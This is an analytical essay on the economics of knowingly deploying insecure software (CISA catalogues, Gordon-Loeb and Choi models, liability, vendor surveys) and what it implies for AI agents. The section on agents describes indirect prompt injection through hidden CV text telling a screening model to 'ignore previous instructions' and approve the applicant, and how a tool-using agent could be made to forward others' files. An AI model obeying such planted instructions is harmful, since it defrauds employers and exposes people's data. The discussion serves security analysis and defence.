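# Why enterprises knowingly deploy insecure software, and what that predicts for AI agents

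## What it means to deploy insecure software knowingly

Companies often sell or run software that they know has security flaws. The decision usually looks like an ordinary scheduling question. Suppose a company that sells appointment-booking software to dental practices plans to release a new version on Friday. On Wednesday, an automated scan finds a serious flaw in an open-source component of the product. Replacing the component would take a week of testing, a large customer is waiting for the new version, and nobody has yet attacked the product through this flaw. The managers can delay the release, or they can release on Friday and fix the flaw afterwards. Economists and security researchers have asked since about 2000 why companies so often release the software anyway. The question now also applies to AI agents, which companies connect to their email, files and databases even though attackers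 can trick the agents.

### How organisations track and rank flaws

The flaw in the booking software is a vulnerability, which means an attacker can exploit it to do harm, such as reading private data or shutting a system down. The usual remedy is a patch, a vendor update that removes the flaw. Once a vulnerability becomes public, it normally receives a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, which identifies it in a public catalogue.

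The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a much shorter list, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. According to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a flaw enters KEV if it has a CVE number and a clear remedy, and if reliable evidence shows that attackers have used it or tried to. Published attack code alone does not count as such evidence.

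Most known flaws never reach that list. CISA's *BOD 22-01*, the 2021 order that set up KEV, reports that attackers had used fewer than 4% of known flaws, based on data going back to 2019. That figure covers only attacks that somebody noticed, but it suggests that if a manager releases a product with a known flaw, attackers probably won't use it. But of the flaws that attackers do use, they use 42% on the day of disclosure and 75% within 28 days, so a plan to fix flaws next month is too late for most of them.

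*Product Security Bad Practices* (2025) is voluntary guidance from CISA and the FBI for makers of software used in critical infrastructure. It calls it dangerous to release a product with a component that has an exploitable flaw listed in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog. If the flaw was added to KEV within the 30 days before the planned release, the vendor should issue a patch within 30 days of a fix for the component becoming available. The guidance also advises against releasing a product with a critical flaw in an open-source component, meaning one with a severity score of at least 9 out of 10. A vendor that believes attackers cannot reach the flaw in its product should publish its reasons.

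Managers who release software with a known flaw have made a risk acceptance, a decision to leave the flaw in place. Some organisations record these decisions. In *Assessing risks*, the UK Department for Education tells its teams to weigh the impact of an attack against its likelihood and to track unresolved risks. Often the decision is tacit, and a ticket stays open because nobody returns to it.

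Risk acceptance has become US government policy. In June 2026 CISA (2026) announced BOD 26-04, which requires federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and to defer action on lower-risk ones. Agencies must consider whether the public can reach the system, whether the flaw is in KEV, whether an attacker could automate every step, and how much control a successful attack would give. They must fix flaws with the worst combinations within three days and check for intruders, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*. Flaws that meet none of the criteria can wait for the system's next upgrade. According to Tenable, which sells vulnerability scanners, CISA put 1% of one large agency's flaws in the three-day class and more than 60% in the class that can wait. Whether leaving a known flaw in place is negligent therefore depends on the flaw and on whether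 anyone assessed it before deciding.

Security debt consists of flaws that have gone unfixed for a long time. Veracode's *2026 State of Software Security* (2026) sets the cut-off at one year and finds such debt at 82% of organisations.

### Three senses of "knowingly"

A company can deploy insecure software knowing about a specific bug, or knowing that its product probably contains a certain type of bug. It can also leave an insecure setting on because changing it would break something.

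Like the Friday release, unpatched software involves a specific bug. The vendor has published a patch and the flaw has a CVE number, but the company running the software has not installed the update. This is the clearest case of knowing about a flaw, although a company with thousands of machines may not know which of them run the affected version.

SQL injection usually refers to a type of bug, in which a program runs text typed by a visitor as a database command. The *CWE Glossary* from MITRE, the non-profit organisation that runs the CVE catalogue, distinguishes a vulnerability from a weakness, which is a condition that can contribute to vulnerabilities under certain circumstances. A developer who pastes visitors' text straight into database commands may be unaware of any particular vulnerability, but the practice is a weakness that the industry has documented for more than two decades.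 CISA's *Secure by Design Alert* on SQL injection notes that others have called such flaws "unforgivable" since at least 2007, and that they remain common.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has tried to define "unforgivable" vulnerabilities precisely. In *A method to assess 'forgivable' vs 'unforgivable' vulnerabilities*, the NCSC scores each remedy from 1 to 3 on cost, how widely developers know it, and technical feasibility. A flaw is unforgivable if its remedy is easy, meaning the scores total 3 or 4. The scores assume that the developer applies the remedy from the start, because adding it to a finished product costs far more. Most of the 13 types of flaw on the original 2007 list still exist in some form.

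A maker counts as knowing about a type of bug only if it can name the practice that produces the flaw and had another way to do the job. If a general expectation of flaws were enough, the definition would cover all software. The NCSC cites an industry average of about one defect per thousand lines of code, so the maker of a million-line program can expect about a thousand defects, some of them security flaws.

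Default passwords on connected devices are insecure settings. CISA and the FBI define a default password as one that every unit of a product shares and that nobody has to change during setup. A vendor that ships cameras this way avoids having to give each unit its own password. Leaving Office macros, small programs stored inside documents, enabled is another insecure setting. Attackers sent out documents with malicious macros for years, and companies left macros on because their own spreadsheets depended on them.

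Payment-card fraud is harder to classify. Banks knew that criminals could copy a card's magnetic stripe, which is knowledge of a type of weakness. They also kept accepting the stripe because shops' terminals relied on it, which looks more like keeping an insecure setting.

### Who decides and who bears the cost

The company that makes the booking software is the vendor, and each dental practice that runs it is a deployer. The practice stores the names and health records of its patients, who did not choose the software. An intruder who takes over the practice's computers can also use them to attack strangers, for example by flooding a website with traffic until it stops working.

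Anderson and Moore write in *The Economics of Information Security* that systems are especially likely to fail when the person guarding them is not the person who suffers from the failure. They compare insecure computers to air pollution. The owner of such a computer does not bear the full cost of connecting it to the internet, and the part that falls on others is an externality. They cite the economist Hal Varian, who looked at the market for anti-virus software in 2000. A typical virus of the time used the infected machine to attack the website of a company such as Microsoft. A sensible person might pay $20 to stop a virus from wiping a hard disk, but not to protect a stranger's website. Anderson and Moore see a similar conflict of interests in medical systems, where the hospital directors and insurers who buy the software care about accounts and cost control, while patients care about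 privacy.

Liability, a legal duty to pay for harm, can move such costs back to the people who make the decision. Anderson and Moore cite a long-standing view among legal theorists that liability should rest with whoever can best manage the risk. For the flaw found on Wednesday, that is the vendor, which can replace the component once for all practices. If a practice then ignores the patch for a year, the practice is best placed to prevent the harm. Sometimes one company fills both roles, as when a bank writes its own software.

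### AI agents, prompt injection and the confused deputy

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and data so that it can take actions, such as sending email or changing files. Prompt injection is an attack in which an AI system reads some text as data and then follows it as an instruction.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the NCSC, explains the attack with a harmless example from recruiting. An employer's tool sends a language model an instruction to score whether a CV meets the requirements, followed by the text of the CV. One applicant has added a line in white letters on the white page, telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. A recruiter who opens the file won't see the line, but the software extracts all the text, whatever its colour, and the model receives the employer's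 instruction and the applicant's line as one continuous text. If the model follows the applicant's line, the applicant gets an interview. Security people call this indirect prompt injection because the applicant never interacts with the tool directly.

The hidden line can do little harm if the tool can only recommend people for interview. But if the employer's agent can search the recruitment mailbox and send messages, the attacker could use the line to tell it to forward the other applicants' files. David C advises assuming the worst an attacker could do with direct access to every tool the model can use. The damage therefore depends on the agent's authority exposure, meaning the data access, system reach and power to act that the deployer has given it.

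A confused deputy is a program that misuses its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write files in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics and where the company's billing file also happened to be. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output, and when one typed the name of the billing file, the compiler wrote over it and the billing information was lost. The operating system allowed this because it checked the compiler's permissions, not the customer's. Hardy's remedy was to give the compiler a separate token for each file, which both identified the file and carried the right to write to it. Output for a customer could then go only where that customer was allowed to write.

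The recruiting tool resembles the compiler in the classic confused deputy problem because it uses the employer's authority to act on text that an applicant wrote. David C argues that the classic problem can be fixed, but that prompt injection may never be fully fixed because current models do not enforce a boundary between instructions and data.

A company that deploys an agent therefore knows the type of bug, much as with SQL injection, but not which sentence in which document will trigger it. It may also choose an insecure setting, as companies do with macros, by granting the agent more access than the task needs because a restricted agent would be less useful. But while the company can patch a server at the weekend, it has no patch to wait for with an agent that reads outsiders' text, so it accepts some risk for as long as the agent runs. David C tells the people who own that risk to manage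 it as a lasting one, and says a language model may be a poor fit for a system that cannot tolerate it.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

An economic model can show that a company weighing certain costs and benefits would benefit from leaving a flaw in place, but not that any real manager reasoned that way. Surveys collect the reasons managers give, though people may not admit to neglect, and those who answer may differ from those who don't. Measurements, such as scans of devices on the internet, count how many systems have a flaw but seldom show why. A comparison before and after a new rule or default can show whether the change helped only if nothing else changed at the same time, and usually something else did. Experiments are the best test of cause and effect because the researcher changes one thing and holds the rest fixed, but the setting is often artificial. Incident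 reports establish that something happened and how, but they are a poor guide to how often such incidents happen because many victims don't report them.

There are three of these kinds of evidence about hidden text in CVs. In The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), London technology consultant Fame Razak says he added hidden instructions to his CV that called him "exceptionally well qualified". He received five interview invitations within days, but at least one recruiter found the text and rejected him. Nobody can tell how many invitations he would have received without the hidden text.

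Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 real CVs from the recruiting-software company hireEZ and flagged about 1% as containing deliberately hidden text. More than 90% of those hid only extra material such as lists of skills, a trick applicants were already using in 2019, before language models did much screening. The rest, roughly 140 CVs or 7 in every 10,000, contained instructions. The researchers treat the 1% as a lower bound because their detectors may have missed some hidden text. They inspected 100 of the CVs the detectors had cleared, found no hidden text, and took this as evidence that misses are uncommon. That evidence is weak, because if 1% of the cleared CVs had contained hidden text, a sample of 100 would still contain none more than a third of the time. About one in seven of the flagged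 CVs was a false alarm, and the count does not show whether the hidden text worked.

*Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which two language models ranked ten invented applicants for an IT support job, all with the same experience. The researchers added one sentence to a single CV. A sentence much like Razak's, calling the candidate exceptionally well qualified, raised the CV by about four places with DeepSeek-V3.2 and by less than one with GPT-4o-mini. An instruction to rank the candidate above everyone else raised it by about four places with DeepSeek-V3.2 and more than two with GPT-4o-mini. The advantage shrank as more applicants used the trick, and with DeepSeek-V3.2 it had almost vanished once about 80% of them did. The experiment covered one job and two models, and no recruiter read the rankings,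 so it cannot show how many interviews a hidden line would win from a real employer.

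## Economic models of leaving a known flaw in place

### How much protection pays for itself

Managers who release software with a known flaw are weighing the price of a fix against a loss that may never happen. Gordon and Loeb modeled this comparison in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002), and other economists have since extended their model. In it, a firm holds one set of information, such as a customer list, and decides how much more to spend on protecting it.

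In Gordon and Loeb's model, the vulnerability v is the chance that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing extra on security. L is the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that anyone attacks, so a firm that spends nothing extra expects to lose vL. The firm's extra spending is z, and S(z, v) is the chance that an attack succeeds after that spending. They assume that each extra dollar lowers this chance, but by less than the one before, and that no amount of spending lowers it to zero.

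Spending z lowers the expected loss by (v − S(z, v))L, so the firm's net gain is (v − S(z, v))L − z. It should keep spending until the last dollar saves exactly one dollar of expected loss. One of the functions Gordon and Loeb study is S(z, v) = v/(az + 1), where a measures how much a dollar of security achieves. One more dollar then saves vaL/(az + 1)² dollars. That equals one when az + 1 = √(vaL), so the best spending is

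z* = (√(vaL) − 1)/a

Suppose v is 0.5, a is 0.00001 per dollar, an attack is certain, and a successful one costs the firm $2 million. The first $100,000 of security spending then halves the chance of a breach. Before any spending, the expected loss is $1 million and vaL is 10. The best amount to spend is about $216,000, which cuts the chance of a breach from 50% to about 16%. Another $100,000 would reduce the expected loss by only about $76,000, so the firm knowingly accepts the remaining risk.

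Gordon and Loeb prove that, for this function and one other family, the best level of spending never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. With the function used here, the maximum is 25%, and the firm in the example spends 22%. If the expected loss is below $100,000, even the first dollar spent on security reduces it by less than a dollar, so the firm rationally spends nothing and leaves in place a weakness that lets in half of all attacks.

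Gordon and Loeb's second family of functions, S(z, v) = v^(az + 1), gives a different reason to spend nothing. When v is close to 1, spending barely reduces the chance of a breach. With L at $400,000 and a as before, the firm spends nothing if v is below about 0.1, because the information is already fairly safe, or above about 0.7, because protection would reduce the risk too little to justify its cost. Their example is a company's plan to sell a division. So many people could leak the plan that guarding it may not be worth the money. An agent that attackers can hijack with countless different sentences may be in a similar position, since blocking one leaves the others.

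All these calculations count only the firm's own losses. If the same breach also costs customers and strangers $6 million, the total loss L is $8 million, and the best amount to spend rises to about $532,000.

| Spending | Chance of breach | Firm's expected loss | Others' expected loss | Total, including spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | $1,000,000 | $3,000,000 | $4.00 million |
| Best for the firm: $216,000 | 15.8% | $316,000 | $949,000 | $1.48 million |
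| Best for everyone: $532,000 | 7.9% | $158,000 | $474,000 | $1.16 million |

The extra $316,000 would save other people about $474,000 but the firm only $158,000, so the firm doesn't spend it. Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015), in *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms*, show that counting outsiders' expected losses raises the best spending by at most 37% of those losses. Here the increase is about 11% of them. The US Council of Economic Advisers, in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), also cites externalities as a reason private firms may rationally spend too little.

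The gap between what a firm spends on security and what would be best for everyone can be widest where the firm's own stake is small. A firm that would lose $150,000 in a breach has an expected loss of $75,000 and spends nothing. If others would lose a further $600,000, the best amount to spend, counting everyone's losses, is about $94,000.

### A bug with a patch, and a loss that nobody can estimate

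Gordon and Loeb left open whether the 37% ceiling holds for every function that fits their assumptions. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (2006) showed that it doesn't, by constructing functions that meet all the original conditions but for which the optimal spending is close to 50% of the expected loss. When he dropped a technical requirement about how smoothly the function bends, the optimum came close to 100%.

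His construction starts from a threat that a fixed sum of money removes completely, which better describes a known bug with a patch. The managers who learned of the flaw on Wednesday either pay for the week of testing or don't; they can't choose an amount in between. If the testing costs $40,000 and removes an expected loss of $50,000, they should pay, although the bill is 80% of the expected loss. Gordon and Loeb themselves say that their result depends on there being no fixed costs. The 37% figure is therefore a guide to general security budgets, under particular assumptions, and doesn't justify leaving a particular bug unpatched.

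A more serious difficulty is that the firm has to know v, L and a. Gordon and Loeb concede that no simple procedure yields the probabilities, and that the loss is also hard to estimate, especially when it could be huge. In the worked example, a firm that knows the true loss is $2 million spends $216,000, and its total expected cost is $532,000. If its managers believe the loss is $200,000, they spend nothing and the expected cost is $1 million. If they believe it is $20 million, they spend $900,000, which reduces the true expected loss to $100,000, and the total is again $1 million.

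In this model, an estimate that is ten times too high costs a firm as much as one that is ten times too low. Ignorance alone therefore can't explain why firms would spend too little rather than too much. Something must also lower their estimates, and one possible reason is that most managers have never seen a serious breach of their own systems.

The model also treats the firm as a single decision-maker. Gordon and Loeb note that they leave out conflict between senior management and the person in charge of security. A manager whose bonus depends on releasing on time may ignore a loss that will fall on a colleague's budget next year.

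### The race to market

For a vendor, the cost of a fix includes the sales lost while customers wait. Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) explains why that cost can be so large in software. A product is often worth more to each user when more people use it, as with a word processor whose files everyone can open. The first copy is expensive to make, but later copies cost almost nothing. Switching is also expensive for customers who have trained their staff and stored their data in one system. Together these effects tend to produce one dominant firm, and vendors that enter the market early have a large advantage in becoming it. Anderson concludes that "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" is rational in many such markets.

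Suppose the customer waiting for the booking software is worth roughly $500,000, and a week's delay adds 10 percentage points to the chance of losing that customer. The delay then has an expected cost of $50,000, plus the cost of testing. If the flaw has a 1% chance of causing a $2 million loss before the vendor can patch it, releasing on Friday has an expected cost of $20,000, so the vendor releases. If the vendor would pay only a quarter of the $2 million, with the dental practices and their patients bearing the rest, its own expected cost falls to $5,000 and it has even more reason to release.

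Anderson applies the same reasoning to missing protections. A company building a dominant platform needs other companies to write programs for it, and strict security makes that harder. Windows NT had access controls, but they often made no difference because most applications ran with administrator privileges or needed other dangerously powerful services. Users bore much of the cost of supporting such systems.

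Anderson also shows why fixing bugs one by one may gain a vendor little. Suppose a product has a million bugs, each of which turns up once in a billion hours of testing. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds one bug. A defender with 10 million hours of testing finds about 10,000, or 1% of the total, so there is only a 1% chance that the defender has already found the attacker's bug. (Anderson prints 100,000 and 10%, but his inputs give the smaller figures.) This is a reason not to expect much from removing bugs at random, but it is a poor excuse for leaving a published bug in place, because attackers can read the same catalogue as the vendor.

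The race to win a market explains a vendor's first release better than its behavior in later years. A vendor that has won could afford to fix its software, but its customers are locked in and have little power to make it do so. The argument also doesn't cover most deployers, such as a dental practice that ignores a patch, because they aren't in such a race.

### Buyers who cannot see what they are paying for

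A vendor might still invest in security if customers would pay more for a safer product. Anderson uses the economist George Akerlof's account of the used-car market to explain why customers often won't. Suppose 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each are for sale, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers who expect an even chance of getting either will offer $2,000, but no owner of a good car will sell at that price. Once buyers notice that only bad cars are on offer, the price drops to $1,000.

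Secure software can disappear in the same way. If two booking systems look identical and one vendor spent an extra year on security, that vendor has to recover the cost from customers who can't see the difference. According to DFRLab's *Design Questions in the Software Liability Debate* (2024), many people now make this argument about software as a whole, saying that buyers are poorly equipped to judge security and makers pay little when their products turn out to be insecure.

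The same problem arises between a firm and its clients. In *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, a 2024 model from the Bank of Canada, clients can't observe how much a firm spends on protecting them. Firms may try to signal their spending to attract clients, but they still spend too little. In the model, a regulator can correct this by either setting a minimum level of security or shifting losses from clients to firms.

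Anderson describes how independent inspection can fail to solve this problem. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, the vendor pays the laboratory and so has a reason to look for the least demanding one. Under an earlier US government scheme, the Orange Book, by contrast, the government evaluated products that it was going to rely on itself.

The used-car argument fits types of bug better than specific bugs. Outsiders can't easily tell how carefully a vendor's developers handle database commands, but they can look up a specific published flaw by its CVE number. However, a long list of CVEs may mean either that the product is bad or that the vendor searches hard and reports honestly, so a buyer who simply counts them could punish the wrong company.

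Anderson observes that managers often buy products they know to be second-rate or defective because a famous company makes them, and the managers are unlikely to be fired for that choice if something goes wrong. Better information about the product would not change this decision, because the manager is protecting their career and the employer bears the loss.

### When ignoring security advice is rational

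Herley (2009) argues in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* that users who ignore security advice are usually making a sensible choice. Everyone who follows the advice spends effort on it every day, but only the few who would otherwise have become victims benefit.

Suppose an attack hits 1% of users each year and each victim spends 10 hours cleaning up. That averages six minutes per user per year, so advice that prevented every attack would be worth following only if it took each user less than one second a day. Herley also calculates the cost for 180 million American internet users, valuing their time at twice the minimum wage. An hour a year from each of them costs $2.6 billion, so advice that takes that long has to prevent at least that much harm to be worthwhile.

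He applies this test to passwords. People had about 25 accounts and used each password on about four sites, so a rule against reusing passwords would make them remember almost four times as many. The rule helps when an attacker steals a password from one site and tries it on another, but a program that records the user's typing defeats strong and weak passwords alike. Banks covered most of the losses from online fraud, so customers did the extra work while banks received much of the savings.

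Herley uses "externalities" for these indirect costs, above all users' effort, as well as for harm to strangers. Comparing users' effort only with their own losses leaves out harm to the strangers whom an intruder could attack from their machines. Herley's estimates of the benefit also depend on how much fraud there is, and he complains that data on this are scarce. If the losses are much larger than he thought, some of the rejected advice was worth following. The advice against reusing passwords may be an example, since a thief who steals one site's passwords can automatically try them all on other sites.

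The same reasoning applies to a company that asks its staff to approve an AI agent's actions. Suppose an employee approves 20 actions a day and spends 10 seconds on each. Over 250 working days, that takes about 14 hours. If a hijacked agent would cause 100 hours of work, the approvals save time only if they prevent an attack that had at least a 14% chance of happening that year. An employee who thinks the chance is 1% will start clicking "approve" without reading. If the attack would also expose thousands of customers' records, that choice may be rational for the employee but wrong for the company and its customers.

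### Making the vendor pay

If firms underspend on security because others bear the losses, the obvious remedy is to make the firms liable. In the first worked example, a law that made the firm pay the whole $8 million would lead it to spend $532,000, but only if the law worked perfectly. If victims manage to collect only half the time, the firm expects to lose $5 million from a breach and spends $400,000. If any loss above $3 million would bankrupt the firm, it behaves as though the loss were $3 million and spends about $287,000.

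A vendor that has to pay can also respond in ways other than improving its product. *Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security?* (August and Tunca, 2011) compares three policies. Under loss liability, the vendor pays for users' losses from zero-day attacks, which arrive before a patch exists. Under patch liability, the vendor pays users' costs of testing and installing patches. Under a standard, the government requires a minimum investment in security. In the paper's model, each user who doesn't patch raises the risk for all the others, and many don't patch because it is expensive.

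The results depend on how common zero-day attacks are. When the vendor has time to improve its product, the model gives the following:

| Policy | Zero-day attacks are rare | Zero-day attacks are common |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor pays for losses | Can raise both security spending and welfare | Ineffective |
| Vendor pays for patching | Paying the full cost can be best among patch policies | Paying part of the cost helps if patching is cheap, but the policy is ineffective if patching is expensive |
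| Minimum standard | Can do better than either kind of liability | Partial payment for patching does better, unless patching is too expensive |

August, in *A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies*, explains why loss liability performs disappointingly in the model. A vendor that must pay for each customer's losses would rather have fewer customers, so it adjusts its prices to restrict use. Sometimes it also invests more in security, but welfare mostly falls because fewer people use the software. Paying for patches works better because it gets users to protect themselves and one another. August suggests that vendors could offer a discount to customers who agree to patch, since vendors can check whether they have.

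Lam (2015), in *Attack-Deterring and Damage-Control Investments in Cybersecurity*, reaches a similar conclusion about full liability for a different reason. In her model, the vendor can spend money on preventing attacks and on finding bugs before attackers do. When the vendor announces a bug it has found, expert customers take precautions if these are cheap enough, but other customers never do.

Suppose the law makes this vendor pay for all the damage its customers suffer. It still doesn't pay for the hours customers spend patching, so finding bugs after release costs the vendor less than it costs society. The vendor therefore spends too much on finding bugs and, because the two are substitutes, too little on preventing attacks. This is a formal model of releasing software now and fixing it later, even under full liability for damage. Lam shows that a minimum standard for prevention combined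 with partial liability leads to the right amount of both. Full liability would be enough on its own if it also covered customers' time, but courts would find that time hard to measure.

The two models differ over whether the vendor can pass the cost on to customers. Lam's model leaves prices out, so it fits customers who have already bought the software and products funded by advertising. August and Tunca's model lets the vendor set a price, so it fits a company that sells new licences every year. Lam also assumes that regulators can see how much the vendor invests, though she argues that this would not be enough on its own. Neither model supports making the vendor liable for all losses as the only remedy. The history of card fraud gives much better evidence than either model about what happens when lawmakers shift losses from one party to another.

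Prompt injection fits the least promising case in August and Tunca's table, because attackers can keep writing new attacks and the vendor has no complete patch to subsidise. In their model, both kinds of liability are ineffective when attacks often arrive before a patch and patching is expensive. A standard that limits what an agent may do could still help, but it would reduce the damage from a successful attack, whereas the standard in their model makes flaws less likely.

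### Choi's model of deploying AI

Gordon and Loeb's firm protects information it already has. A company considering an AI agent also chooses how much risk to create. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models both decisions together. The firm chooses α, how widely it deploys AI, and d, how much it spends on security. It takes three things as given:

- θ is the capability of the AI.
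- μ is the firm's readiness, meaning gains from better workflows and staff training that make deployment more valuable without making a breach worse.
- λ is how severe a breach would be, given the firm's access controls, the separation between its systems and its legal exposure.

These are index numbers, so a deployment of 2 means twice as much as a deployment of 1 and not two agents or 2%. The firm's profit is

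(θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)] × λαθ − d

The first term is the benefit of deployment and the second is the growing cost of reorganising work around it. In the third term, α/(α + d) is the chance of a breach, which rises with deployment and falls with security spending, and λαθ is the damage. The damage depends on capability because Choi assumes firms give more capable systems more authority exposure before their controls are ready for it.

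Take deployment as fixed for a moment. One more unit of security spending reduces the expected loss by λθα²/(α + d)². Setting that equal to one gives α + d = α√(λθ), so the firm spends d = α(√(λθ) − 1). This makes sense only if λθ is at least 1, because spending can't be negative. The chance of a breach becomes 1/√(λθ), the expected loss becomes α√(λθ), and the two security costs together come to α(2√(λθ) − 1). Profit is now

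(θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ))α − α²/2

and it is highest when

α* = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)

The table gives results at three levels of capability, with μ and λ both set to 4. In the last two columns, outsiders also bear a loss equal to a quarter of the firm's own.

| Capability θ | Best deployment if breaches did no harm | Firm's best deployment | Firm's security spending | Chance of breach | Socially best deployment | Best limit if a regulator controls only deployment |
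|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 in 2 | 1.53 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 1 in 4 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 9 | 13 | 2 | 10 | 1 in 6 | 0.58 | 0.5 |

Deployment falls as the AI's capability, θ, rises from 1 to 4, and recovers by 9. Choi calls this the deployment paradox. The benefit of capability rises in proportion to θ, while the cost of security rises with the square root of θ, so the cost climbs faster at first. Deployment is lowest when θ equals λ. The firm's profit is half the square of its deployment, which gives 2 at capability 1, 0.5 at capability 4 and 2 at capability 9. A firm with the weakest system would therefore refuse an upgrade to capability 4 and gain nothing from an upgrade to 9.

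Breaches also become rarer but more damaging as capability rises. At capability 1, the chance of a breach is one in two and the damage is 8. At capability 9, the chance is one in six but the damage is 72, so the expected loss triples from 4 to 12. The firm knowingly accepts that loss because the AI is worth more to it.

To find the socially best level of deployment, Choi replaces λ with the loss to everyone, which here is 5. At capability 4, the firm chooses a deployment level of 1, but a regulator who sets both deployment and security spending would reduce it to almost zero. If the regulator can only limit deployment and the firm still decides its own security spending, the best limit is slightly lower than that, and at capability 4 it is zero. A modest externality therefore makes a large difference to the best level of deployment when deployment was barely worthwhile.

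Choi's result depends on the assumption that authority grows with capability. If the firm gives every system only the access that the system of capability 1 had, the best deployment is θ + 1, which rises from 2 to 5 to 10, so there is no paradox. Choi therefore favors rules that restrict access, separate systems and contain breaches over rules that cap deployment. In practice, restricting an agent's access may reduce its benefit, since an agent that can't open the mailbox can't answer the mail. The model omits this loss when it holds access fixed.

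Firms may also fix their controls only partly. In an extension, Choi lets the firm pay to reduce λ, at a cost that rises steeply with the size of the reduction. The firm improves its controls until the next improvement would cost more than it saves, which can leave a gap. Choi calls this gap rational security debt, although it consists of weak access controls rather than old unpatched bugs.

When λθ is below 1, the firm spends nothing on protecting its use of AI. Suppose θ and μ are both 4 but λ is only 0.2, because most of the harm from a breach would fall on customers. The firm's best deployment is μ + θ(1 − λ), or 7.2, 90% of what it would choose if breaches did no harm. If outsiders bear four times the firm's own loss, the socially best choice is to deploy 5 and spend 5 on security. This case may describe reckless deployment better than the paradox does, since the paradox predicts that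 firms with a lot to lose will hold back.

Choi notes that the model leaves out competition, defensive uses of AI, and attackers' responses to what the firm does, even though a more powerful agent would be a more attractive target. A company that would sensibly refuse an upgrade if it had no competitors might adopt it because its rivals have, much as Anderson's vendors release early because others will.

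The firm must also know λ, which is probably harder to estimate than a loss from ordinary software. Choi illustrates λ using IBM's figures for the average cost of a data breach, scaled so that the average across all industries is 1, which gives 0.71 for retail and 2 for healthcare. Those figures cover data breaches in general, not hijacked agents, and Choi says the results are not estimates of how much AI firms deploy.

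Suppose capability, readiness and the true λ are all 4, but the managers believe λ is 1. They deploy 5 instead of 1, spend 5 on security and expect a profit of 12.5, but their true expected result is a loss of 17.5. If they had believed λ was 16, they would have deployed nothing and given up a profit of only 0.5. Mistakes in Gordon and Loeb's model cost the same in both directions, but here underestimating λ costs far more than overestimating it, because the firm also builds something larger for attackers to damage.

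The optimistic firm may not discover its mistake for some time. Half the time there is no breach, and the firm earns 22.5, more than its managers expected. They could easily take that as proof that the agent was safe and give it more access.

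## Surveys: what companies say about known flaws and about agents

Gordon and Loeb's model shows when a firm gains by leaving a known flaw in place, but real firms may behave differently. Since 2020, several security vendors have paid for surveys asking whether firms release code they know is vulnerable. Depending on the survey, about half to four-fifths of respondents say their own firm does.

### How many firms admit it

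*Modern Application Development Security* (Gruber, 2020) reports a survey of security and software-development professionals by the research firm Enterprise Strategy Group. Two vendors of code-scanning tools described the result differently. Synopsys (2020) said that 48% of respondents "consciously push vulnerable code to production due to time pressures" (production is the live version that customers use). Veracode's *Nearly 50 Percent of Organizations Knowingly Push Vulnerable Software* (2020) said that nearly half of organisations do so "regularly and knowingly". Veracode also reported that 54% cited release deadlines as a reason and 45% cited finding flaws too late in development. If those percentages cover only firms that released vulnerable code, about a quarter of all respondents blamed deadlines, and the Synopsys wording overstates the role of time pressure.

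Cypress Data Defense, which sells security services, surveyed 250 senior IT and security leaders in North America for a 2025 report. According to Help Net Security's *Inside the application security crisis no one wants to talk about*, 62% admitted to pushing insecure code to production under deadline pressure. Because the wording ties the admission to deadline pressure, the figure does not show how many firms released flawed code for other reasons.

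Checkmarx, another vendor of code-scanning tools, commissions a larger survey. The 2025 edition covered more than 1,500 security leaders, application-security managers and developers in nine countries (Checkmarx, 2025). It reported that 81% of organisations knowingly ship vulnerable code. That figure counts organisations that do so "sometimes or often", and it was up from two-thirds a year earlier (Cybersecurity Dive, 2025). In 2026 the share that did so "often or sometimes" fell to 75% (Infosecurity Magazine, *Three-Quarters of Firms Knowingly Ship Vulnerable Code*, 2026).

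The fall from 81% to 75% may not be an improvement, because regional differences are large enough that a new mix of countries could move the total by six points. In 2025, 32% of Europeans but only 24% of North Americans said that their organisation often released code with known flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Majority of Organizations Ship Vulnerable Code, Study Finds* (2025). The 2026 survey covered 2,350 people in 14 countries.

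A larger problem is that "vulnerable" covers both trivial and serious flaws. A federal agency that followed CISA's 2026 rules exactly, leaving its low-risk flaws until the next system upgrade, would still have to answer yes when asked if it runs software with known flaws, so a yes is weak evidence of carelessness.

It is harder to explain why a quarter of firms did not answer "often" or "sometimes". Infosecurity Magazine's *75% of Firms Deploy Vulnerable Code Amid Pressure on CISOs, Report Finds* notes that only 9% of organisations in the same survey fix more than 90% of their vulnerabilities within 90 days. Most of the others presumably release new versions that still contain some of the old flaws. Some respondents may not have known this, and others may not have wanted to say so.

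### The reasons they give

Respondents to the 2026 Checkmarx survey could evidently give more than one reason for releasing vulnerable code, because the shares add up to 141%:

| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| Other protections reduced the risk enough | 30% |
| They hoped nobody would discover the flaw | 30% |
| They had to meet a business, feature or security deadline | 27% |
| The flaw was too difficult or slow to fix | 27% |
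| They did not detect the flaw until after release | 27% |

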